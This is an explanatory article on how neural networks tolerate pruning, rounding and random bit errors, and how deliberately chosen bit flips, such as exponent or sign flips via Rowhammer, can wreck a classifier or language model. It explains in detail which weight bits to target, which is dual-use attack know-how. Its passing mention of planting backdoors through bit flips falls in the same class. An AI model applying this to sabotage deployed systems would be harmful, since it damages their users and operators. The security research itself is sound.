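# Terminal brain damage in neural networks: how small, deliberate changes to the weights destroy accuracy

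## What does it mean to damage a trained network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which then normally stay unchanged in memory while the network classifies images or predicts the next word of a text. Damaging a trained network means changing its weights after training. An engineer may delete some of them or round them off, noise may alter them, or a memory fault may change a few of the bits that encode them.

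A network shows graceful degradation if its accuracy falls slowly as damage accumulates, and graceless degradation if its accuracy collapses after a very small change. LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleted up to 60% of the weights of a network that read handwritten digits, retrained the rest, and found its performance almost unchanged. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped one bit of one weight in a graphics card's memory and reported accuracy drops of 56% to 80% across five image classifiers.

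The name "brain damage" also comes from the 1989 paper, which called its damage "optimal" because its method picked out the weights whose removal would do the least harm. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) reversed that aim in *Terminal Brain Damage*, a USENIX Security Symposium paper that looked for the single bits whose corruption does the most harm. In a blog post about that work, *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong (2020) traces the idea back to LeCun's paper and complains that research in between had looked only at best-case and average-case damage. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reuse the name in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, which covers language models as well as image classifiers.

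### A network with three weights

A network with three weights in two layers is enough to show how a network computes its output. The first layer takes two inputs, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, multiplies them by the weights w₁ = 0.15625 and w₂ = −0.125, and adds the products to get 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5. It then applies an activation function. Without one, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so the result, called the activation, is still 0.5. The second layer multiplies the activation by w₃ = 1.5, and the network's output is 0.75.

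Suppose the right answer was 1. The loss measures how wrong the output is, and with squared error it is (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625. The gradient lists the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For this network and this input, the rates are −3 for w₁, −0.75 for w₂ and −0.25 for w₃. Training uses the gradient to move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker can use the same list in reverse. Lowering w₁ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, while lowering w₃ by 0.01 raises it by only about 0.0025, so w₁ is the better target. But the gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, so estimates based on it can be badly wrong for large changes, such as those a flipped bit can cause.

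Real networks do the same arithmetic at scale. VGG16, one of the image classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, has about 138 million weights.

### How memory holds a weight

Most of the difference between harmless and ruinous flips comes from the way computers write numbers down. The usual format is float32, a binary version of scientific notation in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa, the digits of the number. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*, give the rule as

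value = (−1)^s × (1 + m) × 2^(e − 127)

where s is the sign bit, m the fraction that the mantissa bits encode and e the whole number that the exponent bits encode. Subtracting 127 lets the format reach negative powers of two. The weight w₁ = 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, so its sign bit is 0, its fraction is 0.25 and its exponent bits encode 124, or 01111100 in binary.

The effect of flipping one bit of this weight depends on which bit it is. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by about 0.000000015. Flipping the highest mantissa bit changes the weight to 0.21875, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.15625. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the exponent field from 01111100 to 11111100, which is 252, and the weight becomes 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, roughly 5 followed by 37 zeros. Hong and colleagues use the same number to illustrate this.

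With the corrupted weight back in the small network, the output rises from 0.75 to about 3.2 × 10³⁸, just under the largest value float32 can hold, and squaring the error overflows to infinity. The gradient had correctly indicated that a slightly larger w₁ would lower the loss, but that doesn't hold for an increase this large.

Shorter floating-point formats have the same problem. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed for machine learning, has the same sign bit and eight exponent bits as float32 but only seven mantissa bits. It stores 0.15625 exactly, and flipping its highest exponent bit produces the same 1.25 × 2¹²⁵. The older 16-bit format, float16, which Lin and colleagues attacked, has only five exponent bits. The equivalent flip there multiplies the weight by 65,536 and gives 10,240, which is far less extreme but still very large compared with neighbouring weights, which are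 mostly smaller than 1.

Quantization replaces each weight with a low-precision number, often a signed 8-bit integer between −128 and 127. Multiplying that integer by a scale factor turns it back into a real value, so the scale factor is the step between one storable value and the next. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that a larger scale covers a wider range of weights but also increases the rounding error, which can be as large as half a step. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) used one scale for each layer, which for 8-bit weights was the layer's largest weight divided by 127.

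Suppose 0.15625 belongs to a layer whose largest weight is 1.27. The scale is then 0.01, the nearest integer is 16, and the network computes with 0.16. In memory, 16 is stored as 00010000. In two's complement, the standard encoding of signed integers, the leftmost bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. Flipping the leftmost bit changes 16 to −112, so the weight becomes −1.12. No single flip can move a weight in this format by more than 128 steps. A flip in a float32 weight can change it by much more, limited only by the range of the format.

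### Three meanings of "small"

Papers on this subject all describe small changes, but they measure size in different ways. Some count the bits that change. Rakin and colleagues, for example, capped the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which the stored bits before and after the attack differ. Others count the weights that change, however many bits change inside each. A third group treats the list of weights as a point in space and measures how far the damage moves it. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change that keeps this distance within a limit, which may apply to the total movement of all the weights or to the largest movement of any one.

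*Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition that doesn't involve bits. It allows a change only if it affects at most n weights and has size exactly ε, a small number fixed in advance.

The measures can disagree widely, as a few worked cases show. The size in the last column is measured as straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes.

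| Change | Bits changed | Weights changed | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the highest exponent bit of a float32 weight of 0.15625 | 1 | 1 | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| Flip the sign bit of that float32 weight | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Flip the sign bit of the same weight as an 8-bit integer with scale 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Add 0.001 to each of ten million float32 weights | about ten million or more | about ten million | 3.2 |

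An exponent flip changes only one bit of one weight, but it changes that weight's value enormously. Changing every weight by a thousandth affects the whole network but moves it only a tiny distance. Evidence that a network tolerates one kind of small change is therefore little evidence that it tolerates the other. A proof that a network tolerates every change of size 0.01 would not cover an exponent flip, which exceeds that limit by 39 orders of magnitude. Hong thinks the misplaced confidence in these systems comes from confusing the two kinds. Earlier work treated a minimal error as a slight change in a weight's value, but the minimal error in a computer's memory is one wrong bit.

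### Accidents, attacks and averages

Some damage is accidental, caused by worn hardware, background noise or a storage fault. Pruning and quantization are deliberate, but engineers who use them try to preserve accuracy, while an attacker chooses changes that reduce it. One way to make such changes is Rowhammer, a memory fault in which repeated access to one row of cells flips bits in nearby rows.

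The damage depends heavily on which bits are flipped. Rakin and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 8-bit weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%. Galil and colleagues found an even wider gap for sign bits. In many of the 48 image classifiers they tested, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits caused no consistent loss of accuracy, but flipping two chosen ones in ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, removed 99.8% of its accuracy.

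Damage can be only partly deliberate, however, and accidental damage can be harmful too. Rakin and colleagues also simulated a version of ResNet-18 with floating-point weights, where flipping the highest exponent bit of a randomly picked weight could be enough to wreck the network. Only the bit's position within the weight was chosen deliberately, and a stray fault could flip the same bit.

Random trials estimate expected harm, the average over all the places where a fault might occur, but security depends on worst-case harm, the damage from a fault in the single worst place. If a network has 90% accuracy, and flipping any one of 1 in every 10,000 bits lowers it to 10% while flipping any other bit has no effect, the expected loss from one random flip is 80 ÷ 10,000, or 0.008 percentage points. The worst-case loss is 80 points. A tester who tried 100 random bits, one at a time, would miss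 every dangerous bit about 99% of the time and might well report that the network was robust. The expected loss is often the right figure to use when planning for accidents, at least where faults are rare and nobody chooses where they occur, but planning for an opponent who can search for dangerous bits requires the worst-case figure.

### Measuring the harm

For classifiers the basic measure is accuracy, the share of test cases the network gets right. Networks start from different levels, so Hong and colleagues divide the loss by the starting value and call the result the relative accuracy drop, or RAD:

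RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

For the 13 chosen flips in ResNet-18, this gives (69.8 − 0.1) ÷ 69.8 = 0.9986, so the network lost 99.86% of its accuracy. Galil and colleagues use the same fraction and call it accuracy reduction.

Hong and colleagues call a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits causes a RAD above 0.1. This threshold is a convention, which they chose because a drop of more than 10% had been hard to achieve with earlier attacks that put malicious examples in the training data. A 10% drop is fairly mild. A network that starts at 90% accuracy crosses the threshold when it falls below 81%, and most users would still call that a working classifier. The count of vulnerable weights can therefore include weights that can't destroy the network.

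The natural baseline is chance accuracy, the score of a network that always gives the most common answer. Chance is 10% for the small-image collection CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, and 0.1% for ImageNet, the standard large collection, which has 1,000. Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18 to 0.1%, so it did no better than chance. RAD alone can mislead, because its value at chance depends on the task. A ten-class network that falls from 90% to 10% is as useless as the damaged ResNet-18, but its RAD is only 0.89.

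Language models need another measure too, since many continuations of a text may be acceptable. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts an existing text. To calculate it, one averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then raises e to the power of that average. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 10,000 has a perplexity of exactly 10,000, which is the nearest equivalent to chance accuracy. Perplexity has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Sun and colleagues report the logarithm of perplexity, which rose from 4.25 to 13.25 in one test of deliberate damage to a small language model. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity rose from about 70 to more than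 500,000.

Accuracy is also a measure of damage when a language model has to answer questions. Galil and colleagues flipped two sign bits in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 30 billion weights, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 0%.

All these measures track a general loss of ability. Hong and colleagues call this indiscriminate damage, and it is what "terminal brain damage" refers to. An attacker can also flip bits to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that leaves the network working normally until an input contains a particular pattern, or to cause an error on one selected input. When Hong and colleagues tried the second kind of attack, they required the RAD to stay below 0.05 while the network misclassified the chosen image. Both kinds depend on leaving overall accuracy almost intact, and they are a separate subject.

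## How much undirected damage does a network tolerate?

Damage is undirected if nobody chose it to do harm. This includes noise and memory faults, and also pruning and rounding, even though engineers do both on purpose. How much damage a network tolerates depends heavily on the kind. Some language models score almost as well with half their weights removed, while one image classifier lost more than a tenth of its accuracy when about 1,800 of its 45 million stored bits flipped at random.

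### Pruning and the saliency of a weight

Pruning permanently sets weights to zero. To prune well, an engineer needs to know how much deleting each weight would raise the loss. LeCun and colleagues called this the weight's saliency. Measuring it directly would mean deleting every weight in turn and testing the network each time. That was too slow, so they estimated it from the shape of the loss around the trained weights.

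They began with a Taylor series, the standard way to approximate a function near a known point. If each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, the loss E changes by

δE = Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + higher-order terms

where the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that gradient itself changes as the weight changes. The numbers hᵢⱼ describe how a change to one weight alters the effect of changing another.

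LeCun and colleagues kept only the curvature term. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, so the first sum vanishes. They also assumed that the harm from deleting several weights is the sum of the separate harms, which removes the third sum, and that the loss is close to quadratic, which removes the rest. Deleting a weight changes it by −u, so its saliency is

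s = ½ h u²

or half the curvature times the squared weight.

Suppose a neuron adds two weighted inputs and its loss is the squared error. The curvature for each weight is then twice the average square of its input. If the first weight is 0.5 and its input has an average square of 0.05, its curvature is 0.1 and its saliency is ½ × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0125. If the second weight is only 0.1 but its input has an average square of 5, its curvature is 10 and its saliency is ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05. Deleting the larger weight does a quarter as much harm as deleting the smaller one, so an engineer who always removed the smallest weight would make the wrong choice.

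The method can fail because it ignores interactions between weights. In the example, the two saliencies add up to 0.0625, but if the inputs always rose and fell together, deleting both weights would raise the loss by 0.1125, because the two errors would always have the same sign. *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning* (1993) introduced a refinement, Optimal Brain Surgeon, that takes such interactions into account. In a test on a tiny network trained on the logical function "exclusive or", it deleted the right weights every time, which neither Optimal Brain Damage nor removing the smallest weights did.

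*Optimal Brain Damage* gives several figures for the amount removed, which are easy to confuse. The main test network had 2,578 weights. The predicted rise in the loss matched the actual rise for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, after which interactions and higher-order terms became too important to ignore. The 60% figure is for about 1,500 deletions followed by retraining. LeCun and colleagues had made the test network by using saliency charts to shrink a network of about 10,000 weights by a factor of four. Automatic deletion then shrank it by a further factor of more than two, so the whole process removed almost nine-tenths of the original weights.

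One of the earlier cuts removed an entire layer. Squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by half on new ones, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer new digits than before. A classifier only has to rank the right answer first, so its outputs can become much less exact without reducing its accuracy.

The damage still depends on which weights the network loses. When LeCun and colleagues deleted weights at random for comparison, the results were too bad to plot on the same scale.

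### Pruning language models

Computing curvatures and retraining both take a lot of computation for a network with billions of weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score that takes less, called Wanda. It multiplies the size of each weight by the overall size of the input that reaches it, measured on 128 sample texts. The method then deletes the lowest-scoring share of each neuron's incoming weights and leaves the others unchanged, with no retraining.

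In the two-input example, Wanda ranks the weights in the same order as saliency does. For a single neuron of that kind, the Wanda score is proportional to the square root of the saliency, and Sun, Liu and colleagues describe Wanda as a renaissance of Optimal Brain Damage. Taking the input into account matters especially in language models, because in those with about 6 billion weights or more, a few internal signals are around 100 times larger than the rest, and a small weight that multiplies one of them can be essential.

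The table shows the average accuracy of several of Meta's LLaMA models on seven tasks after half the weights in their linear layers were removed. Those layers hold about 99% of each model's weights.

| Model | Unpruned (%) | Smallest weights removed (%) | Lowest Wanda scores removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.21 |
| LLaMA-30B | 65.38 | 53.83 | 63.60 |
| LLaMA-65B | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.67 |
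| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.08 | 60.93 | 67.03 |

After pruning with Wanda, the 70-billion-weight model lost almost no accuracy, while the 7-billion-weight model lost nearly six points. Larger models seem to have more weights they don't need. These models date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to later ones.

The choice of weights matters here too. Removing the smallest weights lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 13 points, although it removes the same number of weights as Wanda. Sun, Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter pattern that some graphics hardware can exploit, in which two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. This still removes half of the weights but leaves less freedom to choose which, and LLaMA-7B's accuracy fell to 48.53%. Pruning results therefore show that a network can do without many of its weights, but not that it could lose an arbitrary half of them.

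### Changed answers behind a steady average

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 cases right, then after damage gets five of those wrong and five of the others right, its accuracy is still 90% but ten of its answers are different.

*As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) counted how often pruning changed the answers of two older language networks, BERT and BiLSTM, trained to classify texts. The researchers pruned each network by eight methods, trained 30 copies of every version, and compared the majority answer of the pruned copies with that of the unpruned ones. With half of BERT's weights removed, the majority answer changed for 9% to 13% of film reviews, depending on the method, although they judged the overall loss of accuracy tolerable for most methods.

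On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the results at 50% pruning varied much more between methods. The best method, which scored each weight by its value times its accumulated gradient and retrained the network after each round of pruning, changed 5% of BERT's answers. Deleting random weights before training changed 26%. At 90% pruning, the best method changed 13% and random deletion changed 66%. Because the task has three possible answers, one would expect about the same figure from a network that gave the same answer to every question.

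Two sets of unpruned copies would probably disagree on some texts as well, so these counts may overstate the effect of pruning. But Tropeano and colleagues found that the affected texts tended to be longer and harder to read, and that pruning lowered accuracy on them far more than it lowered average accuracy. A user who mostly has difficult texts would therefore get lower accuracy than the average suggests.

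### Rounding and noise

Rounding changes nearly every weight, but each by only a little. Rakin and colleagues rounded the weights of four ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits without retraining, and accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. ResNet-50, for example, went from 76.15% to 75.84%.

Four bits allow only 16 values, so the steps between them are much larger than with 8 bits. In the earlier example of a layer whose largest weight is 1.27, the step grows from 0.01 to 1.27 ÷ 7, or about 0.18. The weight 0.15625 becomes 0.18, an error of about 16%, and any weight closer to zero than 0.09 becomes exactly zero, which has the same effect as pruning it.

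Rakin and colleagues tested 4-bit weights on four smaller ResNets for CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by 0.06 to 1.6 points. But they retrained these networks with the rounding in place, so the remaining weights could compensate. The result shows that a network can learn to work with 4-bit weights, but it is weaker evidence that a finished network would survive sudden rounding to 4 bits. At 8 bits, three of the four networks scored slightly higher than their full-precision originals. Rakin and colleagues suggest that the small rounding errors may act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting accidental details of its training examples.

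Rounding a network's weights moves them a large total distance. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights. If every layer had a rounding step of 0.01 and the errors were spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, rounding would move the network a straight-line distance of about 10. Flipping the sign bit of one 8-bit weight with the same step moves it only 1.28. The network tolerates rounding because the individual errors are tiny and have no common direction.

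Random noise has a similar effect as long as it is small compared with the weights. Hong and colleagues point out that some researchers had proposed adding noise from a bell-shaped distribution to the weights to protect a network against doctored inputs.

### Random bit errors

A bit error can move a weight much further than rounding does, so the number format matters. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) of the storage manufacturer Western Digital tested how well networks would do without error-correcting codes, which need 10% to 20% more storage space and slow down the loading of weights. In their simulation, every stored bit had the same small probability of being flipped, and they averaged the accuracy over many damaged copies of each network.

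For this, they divided the range between a network's smallest and largest weight into 65,536 equal intervals and stored each weight as the 16-bit number of its interval. Flipping the top bit moves a weight by half of that range, the most any single flip can move it. They did not use floating-point weights because they thought that exponent flips would leave such networks with "rarely any robustness".

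The table shows the effect on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits with about 330,000 weights and one for CIFAR-10 with about 2.8 million. The numbers of flipped bits are calculated from the error rates and these network sizes.

| Task | Errors per bit | Expected flips | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 0 | 99.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 5,300 | 99.5 |
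| Handwritten digits | 0.01 | 53,000 | 97.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.014 | 74,000 | 92.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 450 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00002 | 890 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00004 | 1,780 | 79.8 |

At an error rate of 0.01, about 15% of the weights in the digit network contain at least one wrong bit, and the network still reads 97% of digits correctly. Qin and colleagues defined a network's robustness as the highest error rate at which it keeps 95% of its original accuracy. By that measure, the digit network tolerated an error rate 600 times as high as the CIFAR-10 network did. A larger network that told cats from dogs kept 95% of its accuracy only up to about one error per million bits. Size alone evidently doesn't make a network tolerant of bit errors, even if it helps with pruning.

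The figures in the table are averages. In the digit test, results varied much more between damaged copies as the error rate rose, so some copies did much worse than the average.

Some later descriptions of this experiment don't match its published results. Hong and colleagues write that the CIFAR-10 network lost no more than 5% of its accuracy with as many as 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights corrupted, and Hong's blog post repeats those numbers. In the published results, a network of 2.8 million weights lost nearly 5% of its accuracy after about 890 flips and 11% after about 1,780. The ratio of 2,600 to 2.5 million is close to 0.001, the error rate that the CIFAR-10 network tolerated with Qin and colleagues' safeguard. The figure of 2,600 may come from reading that per-bit rate as a share of weights, but this is a guess.

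Qin and colleagues used one of each weight's 16 bits to check the other 15, and set the whole weight to zero whenever the check failed. This raised the error rate that the CIFAR-10 network could tolerate from 0.00002 to 0.001, or from about 890 bit flips to about 45,000. Zeroing a corrupted weight does far less harm, on average, than keeping its wrong value, because most trained weights are already close to zero.

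Rakin's 100 random flips lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 0.6%, but they were a much milder test than the 100,000 random sign flips that many of Galil's classifiers survived. Rakin's flips came to roughly one error per million bits, and only about 12 of them would have landed on a sign bit. It is fair to compare them with 13 chosen flips, but we learn little from them about how much random damage ResNet-18 could tolerate.

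Both of those experiments limited how far a flip could move a weight: Rakin's used 8-bit integer weights, and Galil's flipped only signs. For float32 weights, Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 1.32% of single random flips in VGG16 cause a relative accuracy drop (RAD) above 0.1, so 100 random flips would very probably include a harmful one.

### Why networks tolerate damage

Networks tolerate random damage partly because they are redundant. A trained network usually has more weights than its task requires, and several of them may do overlapping work. In *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries* (2016), which used image classifiers as a stand-in for injured brains, setting random weights to zero had little effect until that surplus ran out. Accuracy then dropped steeply until the networks were only guessing. The researchers considered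 the intact network artificially resistant to damage, so before simulating injuries they removed the weakest 69.4% of its connections. This lowered accuracy from 98.74% to 91.47%, which increased the share of wrong answers almost sevenfold.

Small random errors spread over many weights do little damage because a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and errors with random signs partly cancel in the sum. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight is off by 0.005 in a random direction. The error in the sum is typically about 0.005 × √1,000, or 0.16. If every error had the same sign, the total error would be 5, and an attacker who picks the direction of each change can come much closer to that figure.

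The loss also has flat directions, in which the weights can move a long way while the loss hardly changes. By the saliency formula, moving a single weight by 0.5 raises the loss by 0.0125 if the curvature is 0.1, and by 1.25 if the curvature is 10. LeCun and colleagues were surprised to find whole groups of weights with such low saliency that they could delete them. Small random changes do little damage if most of the weights they affect are of that kind. This argument holds only near the trained weights, where the formula approximates the loss, so it doesn't apply to a change as large as an exponent flip.

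In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) proved an upper limit on the error in a network's output when each neuron or weight has a small probability of crashing, meaning that it stops contributing to the output. The proof uses a Taylor expansion, as LeCun's method did, and assumes that neighbouring neurons in a layer behave alike, so that when one is lost, others still do nearly the same job. El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted the theorem to cover biological brains and neuromorphic hardware (chips modelled on brains), where such failures are typical. They also used it to compare network designs and to train networks that withstand more crashes.

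The guarantee depends on those assumptions, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses which neurons fail, or a fault that leaves a weight in use with a wildly wrong value.

There is also a worst-case limit, at least for crashes. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) considers a network with one hidden layer, in which no neuron's output exceeds 1. Losing a neuron then changes the network's output by at most the weight connecting the two, so losing N neurons changes it by at most N times the largest such weight. If the output has to stay within 0.2 of the target, the intact network is within 0.1, and the largest weight is 0.01, the network can lose any ten neurons and still meet the requirement. The worst case occurs when all ten have the largest weight and an input drives all of their outputs close to 1. If a typical neuron has a weight of 0.002 and an output of 0.5, losing ten random neurons would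 change the network's output by about 0.01 at most, a tenth of the worst case.

This calculation works because a crashed neuron contributes nothing, so the harm can't exceed what the neuron used to contribute. A weight with a flipped exponent bit stays in the computation, and its new value can be far larger than any weight in the original network, so spare neurons offer no comparable protection.

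## How can one flipped bit ruin a network?

Before Hong and colleagues' work, *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) had tried to attack a network by corrupting the numbers it computes with. *DeepLaser* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2018) points out that this earlier attack existed only as a software simulation and assumed an attacker who knew the network's weights. Breier and colleagues fired a laser at a small microcontroller while it computed ReLU, which made the chip skip an instruction, so the neuron's output was always 0. In simulations on networks that read handwritten digits, they had to disable at least three-quarters of the neurons in the last hidden layer before the attack succeeded more than half the time.

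Spare neurons can make up for a neuron stuck at 0. Breier and colleagues also considered the effect of flipping a single bit in a floating-point number. In their example, 2.43 becomes 622.08 if the exponent bit worth 8 changes from 0 to 1, because adding 8 to the exponent multiplies the number by 2⁸, or 256. They proposed flipping such a bit in the final score of one class so that the network would choose that class. Hong and colleagues asked what such a flip does to a weight, and how many of a network's weights are exposed to it.

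### Testing the weights bit by bit

Hong and colleagues studied 19 image classifiers. Eight classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, six classified CIFAR-10 images and five classified ImageNet images. The digit networks were small, with between 21,840 and 85,670 weights, so the researchers could flip every bit of every weight, one at a time, and measure the accuracy after each of the roughly 11.5 million flips. The same procedure would have taken about 942 days for the ImageNet version of VGG16, so they took samples from the larger networks.

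| Networks | Weights tested | Bits flipped in each weight | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight for MNIST | All | All 32 | All 10,000 |
| Six for CIFAR-10 | All | The eight exponent bits | 1,000 |
| Five for ImageNet | 20,000 at random, drawn five times | The highest exponent bit | 5,000 |

A sample of 20,000 weights is large enough to estimate the share of a network's weights that are vulnerable, with a typical error of about a third of a percentage point. But it covers only 0.014% of VGG16's weights, so it is unlikely to include the most damaging one. The tests of the larger networks flipped only exponent bits. They could miss weights that are vulnerable only through another bit, such as the sign bit, so the measured shares for those networks are lower limits.

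Another problem is that all five ImageNet classifiers scored 4 to 15 points lower on the sampled images than on the full test set, a larger gap than chance would explain with 5,000 images. This hardly matters for flips that ruin a network outright, but it could put some borderline weights on the wrong side of the threshold.

### From the flipped bit to the wrong answer

Suppose a neuron in a hidden layer adds up 1,000 weighted inputs, and the sum is usually around 3. One of its weights is 0.15625, the number from the earlier example. If a certain image gives that weight an input of 0.5, the weight contributes about 0.08 to the sum. Flipping the weight's highest exponent bit changes it to 1.25 × 2¹²⁵, or 5.3 × 10³⁷, so it contributes 2.7 × 10³⁷ instead. A float32 number holds only about seven significant digits, so the other 999 contributions are lost to rounding.

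The sum is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. Suppose the next layer computes scores for three classes, and its weights for this neuron are 0.2 for "cat", −0.1 for "dog" and 0.05 for "ship". The scores are then about 5.3 × 10³⁶, −2.7 × 10³⁶ and 1.3 × 10³⁶, whatever the other neurons contribute. Most classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(xⱼ)

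where xᵢ is the score of class i and the sum runs over all classes. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, and a difference of even 20 makes one class hundreds of millions of times more probable than another. Here "cat" gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0.

The network answers "cat" for every image that sends a positive input to the corrupted weight. If nearly all images do, its accuracy falls to chance. But ReLU in the previous layer sets many activations to exactly 0, and 0 multiplied by 5.3 × 10³⁷ is still 0. An image whose input to that weight is 0 gets its usual answer, which probably explains why some vulnerable weights do only partial damage.

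In a deeper network, later layers may push the value past the float32 limit of 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the computer then records it as infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity or multiplying infinity by 0 gives NaN ("not a number"). Any later sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the network may end up with no valid scores.

### Why it is nearly always the same bit

In the digit networks, flips outside the exponent mostly did no significant damage, and within the exponent the highest bit was by far the most dangerous. This is because a float32 number has a 0 in its highest exponent bit exactly when its size, ignoring the sign, is below 2, and nearly all trained weights are that small. Flipping any other bit leaves the highest exponent bit at 0, so the damaged weight is still smaller than 2. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹²⁸.

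Flipping any of the other exponent bits can do less damage. In weights between about 0.00003 and 2, the three bits below the highest are already 1, so flipping one of them makes the weight smaller. Any of the four lowest exponent bits may be 0, and flipping it to 1 can multiply the weight by at most 256, a factor possible only when the weight is already tiny.

This also explains the direction of the harmful flips. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues published the counts, every flip that caused a relative accuracy drop (RAD) above 0.1 changed a 0 to a 1. Changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight, at most to almost zero, which is the same as pruning it. One of the digit networks, LeNet-5, had 28,879 vulnerable weights and 28,902 harmful bits, so nearly all its vulnerable weights had just one harmful bit.

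The same flip makes even a tiny weight enormous. A weight of 0.000001 becomes 3.4 × 10³². Weights between 1 and 2 become infinity or NaN. The exception is a weight of exactly zero, such as a pruned one, which becomes only 2 because the format treats zero as a special case.

The size of the jump depends on the number of exponent bits. In a format with k exponent bits, flipping the highest one from 0 to 1 adds 2^(k−1) to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^(2^(k−1)). The table gives calculated values for five formats. The two 8-bit floating-point formats in common use are E5M2, which has five exponent bits and two mantissa bits, and E4M3, which has four and three.

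| Format | Exponent bits | The flip multiplies a weight by | 0.15625 becomes | Largest result from a weight below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.3 × 10³⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.3 × 10³⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 5 | 65,536 | 10,240 | 65,504 |
| 8-bit float, E5M2 | 5 | 65,536 | 10,240 | 57,344 |
| 8-bit float, E4M3 | 4 | 256 | 40 | 240 |

Using fewer bits doesn't necessarily make the jump smaller. The jump can be as large in bfloat16 as in float32, and as large in E5M2 as in float16, even though the first format in each pair has half as many bits. The jump is much smaller in E4M3. In the example above, a weight of 40 with an input of 0.5 would contribute 20 to a sum that is usually around 3. That would dominate the neuron's sum, but whether it would change the network's answer depends on later layers.

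### Positive and negative weights

Hong and colleagues found that between 40% and 50% of the weights were vulnerable in nearly all of their networks. This is close to half because trained weights are spread fairly evenly around zero, and in most layers only the positive ones are vulnerable. If the corrupted weight in the example had been negative, the neuron's sum would have been −2.7 × 10³⁷. ReLU turns any negative number into 0, so the network would have lost only one neuron.

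To test this explanation, they trained one of the digit networks with a different activation function, PReLU (parametric ReLU). It leaves positive numbers unchanged, as ReLU does, but multiplies negative ones by a factor learned in training. If that factor is 0.25, the neuron in the example has an activation of about −6.6 × 10³⁶, which outweighs the next layer's other inputs just as a huge positive number would. The network then answers "dog", because the weight for "dog", −0.1, is the most negative of the three and gives the highest score. With PReLU, the share of vulnerable weights in the digit network rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. Capping the activations instead removed most of the vulnerability.

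The first and last layers are exceptions, where negative weights were vulnerable even with ReLU. Hong and colleagues suggest that corrupting the first layer is much like corrupting the image. The last layer feeds into softmax, which, unlike ReLU, does not turn negative scores into 0.

In the last layer, however, a hugely negative score only stops the network from ever choosing one class. With ten digits, the network loses about a tenth of its correct answers, which is right at the threshold for counting a weight as vulnerable. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, it would lose about a thousandth, so this finding may not carry over to larger tasks.

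### What doesn't help

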